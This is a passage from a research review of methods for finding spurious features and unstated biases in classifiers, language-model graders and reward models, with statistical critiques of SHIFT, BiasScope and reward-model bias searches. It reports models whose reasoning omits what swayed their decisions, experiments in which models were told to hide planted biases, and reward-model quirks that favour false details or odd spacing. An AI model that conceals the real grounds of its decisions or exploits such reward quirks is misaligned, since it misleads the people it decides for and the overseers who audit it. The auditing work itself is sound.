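S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl is its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The figures from the biography experiment give

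S = (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 ≈ 0.86,

so SHIFT closed 86% of the gap before retraining.

Neither study tests whether a language model can recognise a shortcut unaided. SAEBench uses the spurious label to choose the features. In the 2024 study, people first decided which concept to keep, and Claude only had to match features to concepts it was given by name.

In Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, the biased classifier relied more on profession than on gender, so Karvonen and colleagues treated profession, rather than gender, as the unwanted signal. Removing it raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered accuracy on profession from 86% to 65%. The procedure worked for removing either signal because nothing in it depends on which one is legitimate.

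Larger autoencoders can make the judge's job harder. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, deleting a fixed number of them became less effective at removing a spurious concept in most designs. They suspect that a broad concept splits into many narrow ones, so "female" might become separate features for pronouns, first names and family roles. A judge then has more features to find and may miss some. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size.

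### Background directions in CLIP

Features need not come from an autoencoder. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, obtained them directly from the weights of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. They studied its attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a picture. A standard matrix decomposition splits what each head does into separate directions:

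W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The head reads information along u and writes it along v, and σ is the strength of the connection. The last four layers have 16 heads each, with 64 directions per head, or 4,096 in total.

An algorithm described each direction with up to five phrases from ConceptNet, a database of over a million concepts. It described one direction as "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". GPT-5-mini then used the phrases and their weights to rate from 1 to 5 how clearly they referred to an outdoor location. The researchers set σ to zero for every direction rated 3 or higher. The table shows the effect on Waterbirds, without any training on that dataset.

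| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, using an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions rated 3 or higher removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random removals show that the ratings mattered. The advantage over removing whole heads is much smaller.

However, GPT-5-mini's prompt did not mention birds. The researchers had already decided that the background was spurious, so the language model only had to recognise descriptions of places. If the classifier's task had been to sort the same photographs by habitat, the same ratings would have led to the removal of the features it needed. To test whether the language model can judge plausibility, researchers would tell it the classifier's task and ask whether each direction could help to tell a waterbird from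 a landbird.

The threshold also removes mixed features. The prompt gives "mountain peak", "hiker" and "hiking boots" as an example that should score 3, so the threshold could also remove a direction that combined a lake with the shape of a duck. Overall accuracy rose, so any such losses were smaller than the gains on this dataset.

### How a language model compared with psychologists

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) compared a language model's judgments of internal features with those of experts. They searched an 8-billion-parameter language model for autoencoder features that control personality traits. For each of 723 candidates, they strengthened or weakened the feature and asked the model how it would behave in various situations. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger language model, judged whether the answers stayed coherent and changed in the direction of the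 trait. Three psychologists judged the same candidates independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| | Psychologists: valid | Psychologists: not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: valid | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Qwen: not valid | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Qwen accepted 286 features, and the psychologists also accepted 103 of these, a precision of 36%. The psychologists accepted 138 features in total, so Qwen's recall was 75%. It agreed with them on 505 of the 723 candidates (70%), but rejecting every candidate would have produced 81% agreement. Cohen's kappa is about 0.31. A similar statistic for the three psychologists averaged 0.74 before their discussion, so they judged the features fairly consistently.

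At this level, Qwen is more useful for shortening the list than for making the final decision. Experts who reviewed only its 286 choices would do 60% less work but miss a quarter of the valid features. Zhang and colleagues divide the work similarly, with a psychologist checking the language model's labels and a panel of three deciding the uncertain cases.

Qwen was asked to judge validity, not spuriousness, and it judged samples of generated text instead of descriptions, so its percentages do not carry over to shortcut detection. Precision also depends on how common the target is. Suppose a judge with Qwen's error rates reviewed the 67 features of the biography circuit, with "irrelevant to profession" in place of "valid". It would correctly switch off about 41 of the 55 irrelevant features and wrongly switch off about 4 of the 12 relevant ones. Its precision would be 92%, but about 14 irrelevant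 features would remain, and retraining the classifier on the original biographies could make it rely on them more heavily.

### Errors in the descriptions

SAEBench measures the accuracy of feature descriptions by having GPT-4o-mini describe a feature after reading passages that activate it, then use the description to predict which of 14 other passages will activate the feature. Ten of these passages are random and four activate the feature, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 71% of the time. A description can therefore get a respectable score and still be too vague to distinguish "nursing" from "women in hospitals".

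A good description score also doesn't show that a feature matters to the network. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-1B and on an untrained copy with random weights. Descriptions of the trained network's features scored only slightly higher, although those features were much better for detecting known concepts and removing spurious ones. Features of an untrained network can still respond consistently to particular words, which is probably enough to make them describable.

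Some features have exceptions that a short description is unlikely to mention. An autoencoder is trained to activate as few features as possible, so a specific feature can activate in place of a general one on some inputs. SAEBench gives the example of a feature for words beginning with S that responds to 95% of them and ignores an arbitrary 5%. If a feature for female pronouns had similar gaps, a judge could correctly reject it and still leave some of the gender information in place. More of that information can remain in the part of the network's activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the biography experiment's autoencoders, this part accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variation in the network's activity, and nobody could describe or judge it.

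Descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature can be misleading about what the feature does. Zhang and colleagues found a feature that was active in 88.4% of sentences about conscientious behaviour and only 9.6% of sentences about the opposite. This pattern suggests that the feature represents conscientiousness, but strengthening or weakening it hardly changed the model's answers. A feature for extraversion had a similar pattern of activity, and strengthening it made the answers noticeably livelier. This problem affects SHIFT less because SHIFT measures each feature's effect on the classifier before anyone judges the feature, and because its judges also see how the feature changes the model's predictions.

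The phrases that describe directions in CLIP can also be misleading. Gentile and colleagues interpret one direction as the letter D, which is visible in the pictures that match it best. The algorithm's top phrase for it was "baby dog", followed by "d'you" and several abbreviations. For another direction, which represents the letter A, the phrases included "keep as pet" and "air to air". A language model that read only these lists could easily mistake the first direction for a feature about puppies. If it were judging a classifier of pet photographs, it might then keep a feature that responds to lettering, such as a photographer's watermark.

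Marks and colleagues could tell their judgments were good because their final test included male nurses and female professors. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody has such examples. In those cases, a wrong description of a feature could go unnoticed until the classifier failed in use.

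## Finding unstated biases in language models that decide or grade

SHIFT, the method from the biography experiment, needs access to a network's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders. But outsiders can still read what a model writes. For example, a language model that screens job applicants can write out its reasoning before it decides. An auditor could learn from that reasoning what swayed the decision, but only if the reasoning includes it.

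*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example where this fails. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application from a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the applicant was Caucasian, the model rejected the application, describing the income as inconsistent with his job and a sign of possible fraud. When he was African American, it approved the loan and described the same income as strong. Neither quoted explanation gives ethnicity as a reason.

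### Stated and unstated factors

A *factor* here is any feature of the input that might sway a decision. It is *stated* if the model's reasoning cites it as a reason, and *unstated* otherwise. The model may or may not rely on a factor of either kind.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured both for six graders, language models that pick the better of two answers. They attached a made-up label to each answer, such as a claim that it dated from 2025 or 1950, then swapped the labels. The shift is the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the grader picked the first answer.

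| Grader | Material | Labels | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 towards 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 30 towards 2025 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 32 towards 2025 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Black or White author | 3 towards White | 46% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3 responded to the dates about equally, but only Qwen3 mentioned them. Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half of its explanations, although ethnicity hardly affected its verdicts. Each test used 100 pairs of answers, so a shift of 3 points could easily be chance. A recent date is arguably a fair reason to prefer a factual answer, but a poor reason to prefer a story.

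Marioriyad and colleagues had to choose the labels themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues leave the choice of factors to a language model.

### From 30 applications to a list of suspects

The pipeline covers three tasks: deciding whether to interview a candidate for a software job (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit a student to a selective university (1,500 synthetic applications). The seven target models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B).

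For each task, software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. The proposer, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 texts, but none of the target's answers, and suggests factors that a biased or dishonest person might use without admitting it. For each factor, o3 also writes one instruction for making it more prominent and another for removing it. GPT-4.1-mini follows the instructions to produce two versions of each application. For gender, the versions may differ only in a first name and pronouns.

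GPT-5.2 then scores sampled pairs of edited versions from 1 to 5 on how well they isolate the factor. A factor stays in only if at least 75% of its sampled pairs score 4 or 5. This check removed 235 of 556 factors (42%), including 65% of the hiring factors. Résumé length failed because GPT-4.1-mini could not lengthen a résumé without adding accomplishments. School prestige failed because many edits changed the degree level as well as the school's name.

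The pipeline can test a factor only if a language model can change it without changing others. Names and pronouns are easy to change, but age and seniority are closely tied to experience, and the edits for both failed completely. The check is also imperfect. GPT-5.2's score was within one point of a human annotator's for 80% of 75 pairs, but two scores chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time.

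### Counting flipped decisions

The next step is to find out whether the target model treats the two versions differently. Suppose that it decides on 1,000 loan applications, each in a formal and a casual version. These numbers are invented:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 600 | 45 |
| Formal version rejected | 15 | 340 |

The model approves 645 formal applications and 615 casual ones, an effect of 3 percentage points. In 940 pairs the decision is the same, so only the 60 flipped decisions bear on whether the model prefers one tone. *McNemar's test* asks how surprising their split is. If tone made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test computes

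z = (45 − 15) / √(45 + 15) ≈ 3.87,

which chance would produce, in one direction or the other, about once in 10,000 tries (p ≈ 0.0001).

The target models choose their words partly at random, so some flips happen by chance, and McNemar's test accounts for this. If the split had been 60 to 30, the effect would still have been 3 points, but z would have been 30/√90 ≈ 3.16 and p about 0.0016.

Because a run tests many factors, the usual 5% threshold is too lenient. The *Bonferroni correction* divides it by the number of tests. With 80 factors, the threshold is 0.05/80 = 0.000625, which the 45-to-15 split passes and the 60-to-30 split does not. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm in a run to at most 5%. This is stricter than UNMASK's false discovery rate, which allows a small share of false alarms, but it also makes the test miss many real effects. Arcuschin and colleagues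 calculate that with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, a fifth of which flip, the test can reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 or 5 points.

The paper also reports that a third of its published effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though these results passed such a strict test. This is probably because the interval formula is meant for two separate groups of applicants and ignores the pairing. Applied to the table above, a formula of that kind gives an interval of about −1.2 to 7.2 points, while one that uses the pairing gives 1.5 to 4.5.

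*Early stopping* saves money. The pipeline tests a factor on a small batch of applications first and adds larger batches while the outcome is open. Checking repeatedly gives luck more chances, so the threshold starts out extremely strict. After a fraction t of the applications, it is

2 × [1 − Φ(z₀/√t)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z₀ is the value of z needed at the end, about 3.42 in this example. Halfway through, p would have to be below about 0.0000013. The pipeline also drops a factor once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. These rules cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for the whole study.

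### The 30% mention threshold

A factor must also be largely unstated to be reported. GPT-5-mini checks whether the target's reasoning cites the factor as a reason. The pipeline drops the factor if more than 30% of the responses to the original applications cite it this way. It applies the same limit to the flipped pairs, where a mention matters most.

GPT-5-mini agreed with the human consensus on 84 of 100 examples. In most of its errors, it marked a factor as cited when people saw no citation, so it is more likely to miss an unstated bias than to report a false one. The exact threshold matters little for most factors, since only 8% of those checked on flipped pairs had mention rates between 20% and 40%.

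Random flips lower the mention rate, so the pipeline can call a factor unstated even when the model cites it every time it matters. In the table above, the 15 flips towards the casual version suggest that about 15 of the 45 flips the other way were also random, so tone swayed only about 30 of the 60. A model that cited tone in all 30 of those cases would have a mention rate of 50%. If the split had been 110 to 80, the same model would have had a rate of 30/190, or 16%, and the pipeline would have called tone unstated.

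This could have affected one of the paper's examples. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 points more loans when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs. The reported statistics imply about 355 flips, with roughly 92 more in one direction than the other, and about 44 in which Claude cited religion. If religion swayed 92 decisions and those 44 were among them, Claude disclosed the influence almost half the time. This doubt doesn't apply to ethnicity, where the same calculation gives about 150 flips and a surplus of 89, and Claude cited ethnicity in only two or three of the flipped pairs.

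### What the models left unsaid

The pipeline reported 52 unstated biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 points (3.4 on average). The table gives an example of each main kind.

| Task | What raised acceptance | Target model | Effect (points) | Cited in flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
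| University | Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Hiring | Spanish ability | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans | Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |

The 52 results represent fewer than 52 distinct biases, because each model and each way of editing a factor counts separately. Gender alone appears in six versions for hiring. Of the 52 results, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favour women or minority groups.

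The gender and race results have a built-in check. Edits that made an applicant more clearly male moved decisions in the opposite direction from edits that made an applicant more clearly female. For GPT-4.1 in hiring, the effects were −3.0 and +2.9 points. If the edits had simply improved the résumés, both effects would have been positive. Karvonen and Marks had also found gender and race biases by hand in the same résumés, with effects of 6 to 12 points.

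This direction of bias does not hold for language models in general. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 models and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between model generations. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore and found an advantage for men with Chinese or Caucasian associations over women with Malay or Indian ones. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that non-White candidates had an advantage when the job advertisement used inclusive language and a disadvantage when it stressed cultural fit. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single job description. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but say they have no direct evidence of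 this.

The other six results are new and concern Spanish ability, English proficiency and formal tone. They are less secure than the gender and race results because some of the edits also changed other details. In the paper's example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants money for a vacation to "just relax", while the formal one wants it for a vacation with family. The edits for Spanish sometimes added experience in translation or bilingual teaching. In the Spanish example, QwQ also gives the candidate's bilingualism as a reason for the interview, so this is one of the cases where it stated the factor.

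Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the Spanish effect extended to language skills in general by adding fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, whereas French and German had little effect and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This hints at a preference linked to ethnicity, but none of the effects remained significant after correction, and the four models tested did not include QwQ. In another experiment, with Gemma 3 12B, adding Spanish raised acceptance by 0.7 to 2.6 points, while adding a statement that the candidate was willing to relocate raised it by 2.2 to 3.1 points.

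A stated factor can have a far larger effect than any of these. In hiring, English proficiency raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses, so the pipeline filtered it out.

A model with few unstated biases isn't necessarily fair. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in university admissions, but it referred to applicants' race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted minority status in their favour. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned a person's background and called it irrelevant. The paper's formal definition counts this as stating the factor, although its description of the filter says that a mention counts only if the model uses the factor as a reason. The filter could therefore remove cases in which a model calls a factor irrelevant but still responds to it, which is arguably more misleading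 than not mentioning the factor at all.

### Planted biases and repeated runs

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the pipeline finds real biases by planting some in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed it to favour one side or the other on each of 20 factors, and either to hide this or to be open about it. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), always in the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 overt ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini misclassified them as stated by Gemma.

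The planted biases were much easier to find than natural ones. The secret instructions told Gemma always to approve one group and always to reject the other, which should move decisions by far more than 3 points. The planted factors also came from a list the same proposer had made earlier, so the experiment could not show what the proposer overlooks.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-3.5 agreed with more political statements when it answered as a Republican, and it mentioned this role in 18% of cases. When also instructed to conceal the role, it never mentioned it, but the effect persisted. Training a model to reason at length did not reduce the number of unstated biases in loan decisions. QwQ-32B, which had this training, and an ordinary model built on the same base each had three. For both, the filter removed about 97% of the factors with a significant effect because the model had stated them.

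Results vary between runs. In five runs on loan decisions with Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline found a gender bias every time, biases for proficient English and formal tone four times, and a bias for minority ethnicity twice. No run contradicted another. A single run that finds no ethnicity bias is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds, but small estimates rarely pass their test, so the effects they report tend to be exaggerated.

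The pipeline also does not check whether a factor is legitimate. In a side experiment, the only factor it reported was a lower ratio of loan to income, which any lender should consider. (The reported p-value of 0.001 is above that experiment's corrected threshold of 0.00018, so the result should not have passed.) The proposer is prompted to suggest factors that should not matter, but the pipeline does not check its suggestions against the task. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that to the user. A separate plausibility judgment on each reported factor would take very little compute and could at least distinguish a legitimate factor like the loan ratio from an illegitimate one like the applicant's ethnicity.

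### Searching for biases in graders

Developers use graders to compare models and select training data, so a grader's biases can spread into other systems. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for these biases automatically. It begins with seven known ones, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that cite authorities.

The search uses RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites each worse answer to appeal to one of the known biases while trying to keep it worse. The grader compares the rewritten answer with the better one and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, it has to justify its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more errors. The teacher reads these explanations, names the bias that seems to have caused each mistake, and merges duplicates.

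BiasScope then tests each new bias on JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In each pair, one answer is objectively right and the other is subtly wrong. The teacher rewrites all the wrong answers so that a grader with the bias would favor them. If the grader's error rate rises, BiasScope treats the bias as validated and adds it to the list for the next round. The process runs for at most four rounds.

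Arcuschin and colleagues generate candidate biases without the model's explanations and use the explanations only to remove factors mentioned in them. BiasScope draws its candidates from the explanations and never checks whether a bias is stated. If a grader's explanation omits what influenced its decision, as GPT-4o's did with dates, the teacher has to guess the cause from the answers.

The table shows the error rate before the rewriting and the average over the validated biases afterwards. Guessing would give 50%.

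| Grader | Validated biases | Error before | Error after | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 |

The rise averaged 6.9 points and was largest in mathematics (11.1 points). Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had fewer validated biases, though more consistent verdicts could also lower the count.

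### When any rise counts

BiasScope's acceptance rule is far weaker than McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. If a rewrite made no difference on average, the error rate would still rise about half the time, and BiasScope would validate the bias. The averages in the table are also bound to show a rise, because they include only biases that raised the error rate.

For Qwen3-8B, BiasScope validated "moral licensing" (the idea that good behaviour excuses later bad behaviour) because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three verdicts out of 620. Even on the unedited pairs, the error rate varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round. If 30 verdicts had become wrong and 27 had become right, McNemar's test would give z = 3/√57 ≈ 0.40, or p ≈ 0.69. The evidence is stronger for 12 of this model's 14 biases, each of which raised the error rate by at least 3.8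 points, or about 24 verdicts. If 60 verdicts had changed in total, z would be about 3.0, which would still be significant after correcting for 14 tests.

Several graders were barely better than guessing on the original pairs. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 48.6% of them wrong and had the most validated biases. A guesser's verdicts change easily with the wording. If half of the 620 verdicts flipped at random, the error rate would typically move by almost 3 points in either direction, and counting only the rises would give an average of more than 2 points without any bias. The reported average rise was 4.5 points and took the error rate above 50%, which guessing alone would not do consistently. So the rewriting probably had some real effect, but many of the 48 named biases could be due to chance.

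Even with a significance test, BiasScope would lack a control in which the teacher rewrites an answer without adding a bias. A strong teacher may make a wrong answer more persuasive whichever bias it adds. The list of biases for Qwen2.5-1.5B supports this suspicion, since it includes preferences for both novel and familiar solutions, and for both simple and complex explanations. These opposite edits all made the grader worse, whereas opposite edits in the hiring experiments had opposite effects.

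Some of the effect also comes from length. On RewardBench, the rewritten answers were about a third longer than the originals, and Llama's error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to about the original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. Mistral's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1% after the cut. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, because cutting answers padded only for length brought the error rates below the original ones. But cutting the rewritten answers removed most of the rise in errors. Cutting an answer also removes its ending, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

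Rewriting can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so that choosing it is no longer an error. The two answers agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. That difference is small next to the average rise, but larger than the smallest rises that BiasScope accepted.

BiasScope also needs a plausibility judgment. In one variant, the teacher classified Mistral's assumption that a pufferfish is unsuited to public office as "speciesism".

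The discovered biases still have practical value. Lai and colleagues trained two graders on preference data in which the teacher had rewritten the worse answers to appeal to these biases. On RewardBench, Mistral's error rate was 14.3% before training, 20.6% after training on the ordinary data and 13.3% after training on the rewritten data. For Llama the figures were 21.5%, 23.2% and 20.3%. Training on answers that the teacher had made more persuasive in some other way might have helped just as much. (Reward models have biases of their own.)

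### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They took ten of the biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B and rewrote the wrong answer in each of the 620 JudgeBench pairs in ten ways, which gave 6,200 pairs. They kept the 1,341 pairs on which another model, Qwen3-32B, chose wrongly in both orders of the answers. Human reviewers then removed 163 pairs whose two answers agreed, leaving 1,178.

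| Grader | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average rise is 25.9 points, but it does not measure the effect of the biases alone. The filter kept pairs that a capable model got wrong, and many of those were probably hard before the rewriting. A fair comparison would use the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs. The result still shows that weaknesses first identified in a very small model can help build difficult tests for much larger ones.

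In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested seven graders, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on JudgeBench-Pro. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a grader as robust only if it was right both times. This robustness fell more than any other ability they could compare with the original JudgeBench, but the graders' ranking on it was fairly stable across benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

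Answer order is another reason for caution about small changes in BiasScope's error rates, because Lai and colleagues randomised the order in its tests instead of trying both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 16 graders on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary conversations. Changing the order altered most graders' verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, at least 2.4 times as often for three of them. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it altered verdicts about 0.6 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench.

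## Finding and removing biases in reward models

The graders in the previous section explain their verdicts, and BiasScope searched those explanations for possible biases. But a reward model only outputs a number for each reply, so candidate biases have to come from patterns in its scores or from someone's guess. UNMASK searched a benchmark's preference data, not a reward model's scores.

### A bias as a disagreement between two models

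Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a bias as an attribute of replies that the reward model prefers and a trusted judge disprefers. An attribute is anything a short description can pick out, such as ending with "Hope this helps!". For each attribute A, a language model rewrites sampled replies so that they have the attribute and otherwise change as little as possible. This produces pairs of replies to the same prompt, from which the method computes

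R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the reply with A, counting a tie as half.

An attribute A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. Suppose the reward differences in four pairs are 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.3, and the judge prefers the reply without the attribute in three pairs and rates the fourth a tie. Then R(A) = 0.5 and J(A) = 0.125, so A is a bias.

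The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared whole replies without having to assess whether the attribute could legitimately matter. The drawback is that if Claude also prefers padded answers, J(A) for padding is above 0.5, and padding counts as a merit under the definition.

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. Wang and colleagues searched 20 topics separately, including Python debugging, conspiracy theories and ideas for TikTok videos, because a reward model may have a preference in one topic only. In a check on seven formatting features, Skywork preferred only bold text across a broad mix of prompts, but for how-to guides it also strongly preferred lists. (A list is a sensible format for a how-to guide, so that preference may be legitimate.)

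### From sampled replies to tested candidates

For each topic, six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters wrote replies, and Skywork scored them. A proposer then read several replies to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggested features that distinguished the high-scoring replies from the low-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues did not tell it that they were looking for reward-model biases, in case it simply recited the well-known ones. They also inverted the scores so that the replies Skywork scored highest appeared to be the worst, which encouraged the proposer to look for faults in them. Merging similar suggestions left 64 candidates.

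An evolutionary search then improved the candidate attributes over several rounds. In each round, GPT-5-mini added every attribute to replies for 16 or 32 prompts, and the method computed R(A) and J(A). It discarded weak candidates and kept those closest to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of attributes that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model wrote four variations of each survivor for the next round.

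The final test of each topic's candidates used new prompts and three rewriters: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A single rewriter might have a habit, such as making every reply a little friendlier, and that habit could raise the reward regardless of which attribute the rewriter adds. Models from three companies are less likely to share such a habit. After a Bonferroni correction and a manual check for duplicates and harmless attributes, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained.

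Wang and colleagues then tested these 17 on prompts not used in any earlier step. A candidate had to pass with at least two of the three rewriters, so they took the second-smallest of its three p-values, doubled it, corrected it for multiple tests, and required the result to be below 0.01. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

Some of the 17 candidates are hard to interpret because the original replies were bare refusals. One of these attributes is a description of the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. In an example about sneaking into a concert, the original reply is "I can't fulfill that request," and the rewrite has 29 words. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same, which is impossible with a five-word reply. Skywork may simply give higher scores to refusals that say something more.

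Whether other candidates count as biases depends on the judge's taste. One was advising people who believe conspiracy theories to see a mental health professional if the topic distresses them. This advice is patronising to someone who thinks Tupac is alive, but could help someone who is distressed.

### How the search reached triple spaces

The strangest discovery was that, on prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics, Skywork often scored a reply higher when all its words were separated by three spaces. The table tracks this attribute through the search.

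| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Words separated by extra spaces | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Words separated by exactly three spaces | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The proposer suggested typing errors because one of the sampled replies contained a typo. The guess was wrong, since Skywork gave lower scores to replies with errors. The first variation lowered scores even more. Both attributes probably survived because the judge rated them so low. No attribute can have a J(A) below 0.00, so one with that score is on or near the frontier even when its R(A) is poor. The next variation replaced faulty words with faulty spacing, and R(A) became positive.

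A proposer that only compared the sampled replies would have missed this bias, because none of them had triple spaces. Causal common sense would not suggest that a reward model gives higher scores to replies with extra spaces either. It was useful later, when the judge had to recognise that extra spaces do not improve an answer. Adding spaces is also an unusually clean edit because it leaves the words unchanged. The bias appeared in most, but not all, of the conversational topics that called for plain text.

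The search can also stop at a description that is too narrow. For questions about made-up events, it found that Skywork might favour an unsourced quotation from a named official. In one example, the rewriter adds that "Jane Doe", a newspaper editor, said "That's false." Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own attribute, which was adding specific false details about the event. Its R(A) was 2.52, several times the figure for triple spaces, and the judge preferred the false details in only 15.6% of pairs.

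Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds of search work better than a single large batch of guesses. They compared three searches that each tested 320 attributes, measuring the strength of the biases found and how much their descriptions differed from each other. Five rounds with four variations per surviving attribute gave the best results, followed by three rounds with eight variations, and then a single round (best-of-N search). But they ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any biases, so this is weak evidence that repeated rounds are better in general.

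They also tested recall by planting biases. They chose three features that code can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. For each feature, they raised the reward model's score for replies that had it, lowered the score that stood in for the judge's opinion, and added random noise to both. The proposer could still suggest the "Sure" opening when the noise was much larger than the bias. It did best when the sampled replies included a fair share both with and without the feature.

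This result is only weak evidence about unusual biases. The test covered only the first step of the method, each estimate came from ten trials, and any language model might suggest each of the three features. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably missed no obvious and widespread bias, but they do not conclude that they found every bias.

### Explanations that must predict the score

Wang and colleagues' search finds general tendencies. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, ask why a reward model scored one particular reply above another. A language model can always produce a plausible answer, so they test each explanation with two edits. ADD introduces the supposedly rewarded behaviour into the lower-scored reply, and REMOVE takes it out of the higher-scored one. An explanation passes both tests if

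reward(lower reply + behaviour) > reward(lower reply), and

reward(higher reply − behaviour) < reward(higher reply).

One prompt asked why cattle can fly. The explanation for the better reply's higher score was that it answered directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse reply raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the better reply lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

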